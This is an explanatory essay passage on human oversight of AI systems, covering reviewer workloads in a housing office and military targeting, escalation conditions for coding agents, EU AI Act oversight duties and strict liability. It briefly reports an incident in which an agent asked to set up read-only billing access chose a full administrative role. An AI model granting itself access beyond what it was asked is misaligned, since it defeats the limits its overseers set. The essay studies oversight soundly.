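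People find ways around permission requests that come too often. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

One remedy is to have fewer but stronger review points. Baum and colleagues propose that the person set limits before the agent starts and inspect the results after it finishes. While working, the agent hands a decision back to the person only when the decision meets an *escalation condition*, such as uncertainty above a set threshold. For a coding agent, sensible conditions would cover any action that is irreversible or sends data outside the company.

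Written limits also give an automated check something to compare the agent's actions with. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Moving the review to the end can leave the reviewer with more code than she has time to read. Some companies let agents work overnight and deliver changes by morning. Suppose an agent changes 8,000 lines and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. She needs 20 hours to read them all, and the next batch arrives in 24. She can run tests, read only the parts that handle money, passwords or deletion, and send back any change too large to review. Her approval should then record which parts she read. Otherwise, after a failure,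 her employer can treat her signature as covering all 8,000 lines.

### How many cases one person can review

Suppose a city uses an AI system to recommend who should get housing support. It makes 1,200 recommendations a day, and 3 percent of them, or 36, are wrong. A proper review of a file takes ten minutes, and each overseer has six hours a day for reviewing. The number of overseers needed is:

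cases per day × minutes per review / minutes each overseer has per day

That comes to 1,200 × 10 / 360, or 34 people. The city appoints four.

If four reviewers must sign off on every file, each has 72 seconds per file. A ten-minute review might catch 80 percent of errors, and a 72-second glance 10 percent. These rates are invented, but a manager could measure real ones by planting errors in the files.

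| How the four overseers work | Files seen | Errors in those files | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at every file | 1,200 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Review a random sample properly | 144 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Review the most doubtful files properly | 144 | 18 | 14.4 |

The last row assumes that the city can pick out 144 files containing half of the errors, perhaps by looking for missing documents or contradictory records. If it can't, slowing down gains nothing, because the overseers catch a larger share of the errors they see but see far fewer errors. The city should still review a few files at random to find out what its selection misses.

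Hurried overseers who only glance at each recommendation can add more errors than they remove. If they wrongly reverse one correct recommendation in 200, they introduce almost six errors a day and remove fewer than four.

An overseer's role becomes nominal when the time available per case falls below the minimum needed to find an error. If it takes three minutes just to open a file and compare it with the recommendation, one overseer can manage 120 files a day and four can manage 480. The city can still collect 1,200 signatures a day, but at least 720 of them will be for files that no one has properly checked.

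As software becomes more accurate, overseers encounter fewer errors, and people are bad at watching for rare events. An overseer who reviews 36 random files a day encounters about one error a day at a 3 percent error rate, but only about one every 28 working days at 0.1 percent. Planting errors in the files would keep the overseer in practice.

### When officials say that a human makes the final decision

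Armed forces can use AI to find, rank or describe possible targets while an officer approves each strike. An official who says "a human makes the final decision" is describing the officer's authority. Whether the officer also has control depends on the same calculation as in the housing office, with much more at stake.

Suppose a headquarters approves 600 targets a day and has five officers on duty around the clock. Each target gets 12 minutes of an officer's time, or six if other duties take up half the shift. Six minutes is enough to read a summary, but probably not to obtain a new image of the building. If the military's database still lists a building as a barracks two years after it became a clinic, an officer who checks the AI system's recommendation against the database it used will confirm the mistake. More time would not help her unless she also had a source that the system did not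 use.

The laws of war require attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander who sets the pace of approvals largely determines how much checking is feasible for the officer who approves each target, so the commander should answer for the pace even if the officer signs the approval. The people who maintain the target database should answer for out-of-date information in it.

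After a wrongful strike, an investigator would need to know:

- how many targets the officer had approved on that shift, and how long she spent on this one
- whether the AI system proposed the target or only organised information about it
- which sources she saw and how old they were
- how often officers rejected targets, and what happened to those who did

Governments have security reasons to withhold these facts, and an interest in hiding any that are embarrassing. Until the facts are released, "a human decided" and "the AI got it wrong" are both incomplete accounts. Saying that a human decided can turn the officer into a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, while blaming the AI lets the commander who set the pace avoid responsibility.

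Armed forces could focus their review on the dangerous cases, for instance by delaying any strike near homes, schools or hospitals until an independent source confirms the target. This would slow the campaign, which is a military disadvantage when targets move. Gaube and colleagues note that scholars have questioned whether meaningful human oversight is ethically defensible at all for lethal autonomous weapons.

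### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it would cover the city's. Many of the uses it classes as high-risk involve decisions about people, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The Act divides the duty of oversight between the *provider*, who develops a system, and the *deployer*, who uses it.

Article 14 deals with design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

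- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a wrong match can do great damage in those fields.

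The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article sets a maximum caseload, so the city could train its four overseers, give them an override button and claim to comply, although 72 seconds per file is hard to reconcile with "effectively" or "necessary support".

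Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and run it unchanged indefinitely without either duty.

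Providers are also waiting for the technical standards that would specify what compliance requires. In October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, listed only one harmonised standard as published, which covers quality management.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) trace a mismatch within the Act itself to how it divides these duties. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. For example, the company that sold the city its software can design a clear screen, but the city decides whether to hire a fifth overseer.

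Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read Article 26 as giving deployers the same duty wherever they control the causes. They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty by just posting a notice. A warning about over-reliance informs overseers, but it doesn't make them better able to check a file in 72 seconds.

The duty is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval rarely proves that an overseer was biased toward the machine. Often nobody can establish the right answer either. Suppose a provider's fairness rule requires women's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of men's, and a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 75 percent, which breaks the rule, yet an overseer could reasonably conclude from the candidates that the selection was fair. A court could not find the overseer biased just for agreeing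 with the machine.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps on decisions. The time stamps can also protect the overseer, because a record of 300 approvals every day is strong evidence that the employer designed a job nobody could do.

A provider can avoid Article 14 by assessing its own system as not high-risk because it only supports a human's judgement, but people over-rely on supporting tools too. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA judgment that complying with both articles does not guarantee that a decision falls outside the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

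### The power to stop the whole system

Overriding a decision corrects only one case, so an overseer also needs the power to stop the system. If an overseer in a housing office finds the same mistake in ten files in one morning, it may be affecting hundreds more people.

The employer should put in writing what justifies a stop, that the overseer needs nobody's permission to make one, and that a manager who restarts the system must record why. It should also promise not to punish a stop made in good faith, even if the system turns out to have been working properly. The "safe state" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act needs defining for each job. Halting a robot arm is usually safe, but halting housing support may leave families without money for rent, so the safe state for that system is to continue existing payments and send urgent applications to staff.

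Stop controls are easier to use when they halt only part of a system's work. Someone who can pause just the applications from one district, or just the refusals, will act on weaker evidence than someone whose only option is to shut down the whole department.

Some overseers, such as judges, already have protected authority. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers judges who oversee the decision-support systems they use, reviewing each output and deciding whether to override, disregard or defer to it. A judge's independence makes it harder for a manager to punish her for disagreeing with the system. However, it does not give her more time, and the power to stop a system does not help someone who cannot see that it is failing.

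### Who answers when the overseer misses something

Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In *real-time* oversight, somebody corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In *systemic* oversight, developers or managers look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. In *compliance* oversight, somebody enforces legal and contractual duties. Overseers must be able to pass problems between layers, since the person who spots a repeated error often can't change the software.

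Layers of oversight can also lead everyone to assume that someone else is watching. When the framework's developers applied it to a hiring system, they found this risk with two people who both had the title of overseer. Each duty therefore needs one named holder. In the housing office, the overseer would answer for how he reviewed the files he was given time to review, his manager for the caseload, the provider for faults it knew about, and the head of department for the decision to use the system.

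Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection when AI agents are used, and each points to a different place to look for responsibility. Someone may have written the wrong limits, the software may have failed to turn good limits into working constraints, the agent may have broken them, or nobody may have checked the results. Only some of these possibilities concern the person who was supervising the agent.

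Ben Green, who found little evidence that human oversight policies work, proposes shifting the burden from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to justify using a program and show that its oversight plan works before a democratic body approved it. The city would then have had to publicly defend 72 seconds of review per file before launch. That could have exposed the problem before a family lost its home. But an agency that wants the savings may produce a flattering evaluation, and advance approval doesn't help a person whose case is later decided wrongly. Advance approval works best alongside a reviewer, with the institution accountable for whether the reviewer can do the job.

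### Replacing the reviewer with liability

A more radical remedy is to remove the reviewer and make the deployer *strictly liable*, meaning that it must compensate anyone harmed by a wrong output even if nobody was careless. Liability then falls on the party that chose the system and can change or drop it, and there is no longer an overseer to blame.

The housing example shows when this makes economic sense. At a 3 percent error rate, overseers who review random files spend about seven hours on each error they catch, which costs £208 at £30 an hour. If a wrong refusal costs a household £2,000 and the city must pay, the city saves money by keeping the overseers. At a 0.1 percent error rate, catching one error costs £6,250, so the city saves money by letting the errors through and compensating the households.

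This depends on households claiming compensation. If only one in ten wrongly refused households realises the mistake and claims, each error costs the city £200 on average, slightly less than the cost of catching it. The city would then dismiss its overseers even at the 3 percent rate, and nine in ten of those households would get nothing.

Strict liability is therefore a good substitute for review when victims notice the harm and money can repair it, as when a coding agent deletes a customer's data. It is a poor substitute when a system refuses someone without explanation, because the person may not know they were harmed, and a worse one when someone dies, because money cannot repair that. For high-risk systems in the EU, strict liability could only supplement review, because Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight regardless of who is liable.

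### What weak oversight is still good for

A person who misses most errors may still catch the absurd ones. Even in 72 seconds, an overseer might notice that the system has recorded a four-year-old as the head of a household. People and machines also tend to miss different things. The six dangerous commands that only the testers caught were a tiny share of the total, but if one of them would have erased a company's last backup, catching it could have justified many checks that found nothing.

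Keeping people involved also slows the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. If a city dismisses everyone who can assess a housing application, it has nobody to take over when the system fails.

These benefits justify an oversight role that is limited and honestly described. An employer who assigns an overseer to catch gross errors should state this in the contract, and should not hold the overseer responsible for missing subtle errors or cite the overseer's presence as proof that the system is safe.

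The best use of a small staff may be to hear appeals. An applicant can explain that she left her last address because of violence, which no file mentions. This gives the overseer independent information he lacked. Suppose 60 people a day appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes. The appeals would take 20 of the 24 hours that the city's four overseers have between them each day. They could hear every appeal properly and spend the remaining four hours reviewing 24 randomly chosen refusals, since the people least able to appeal may be the ones who most need the money.
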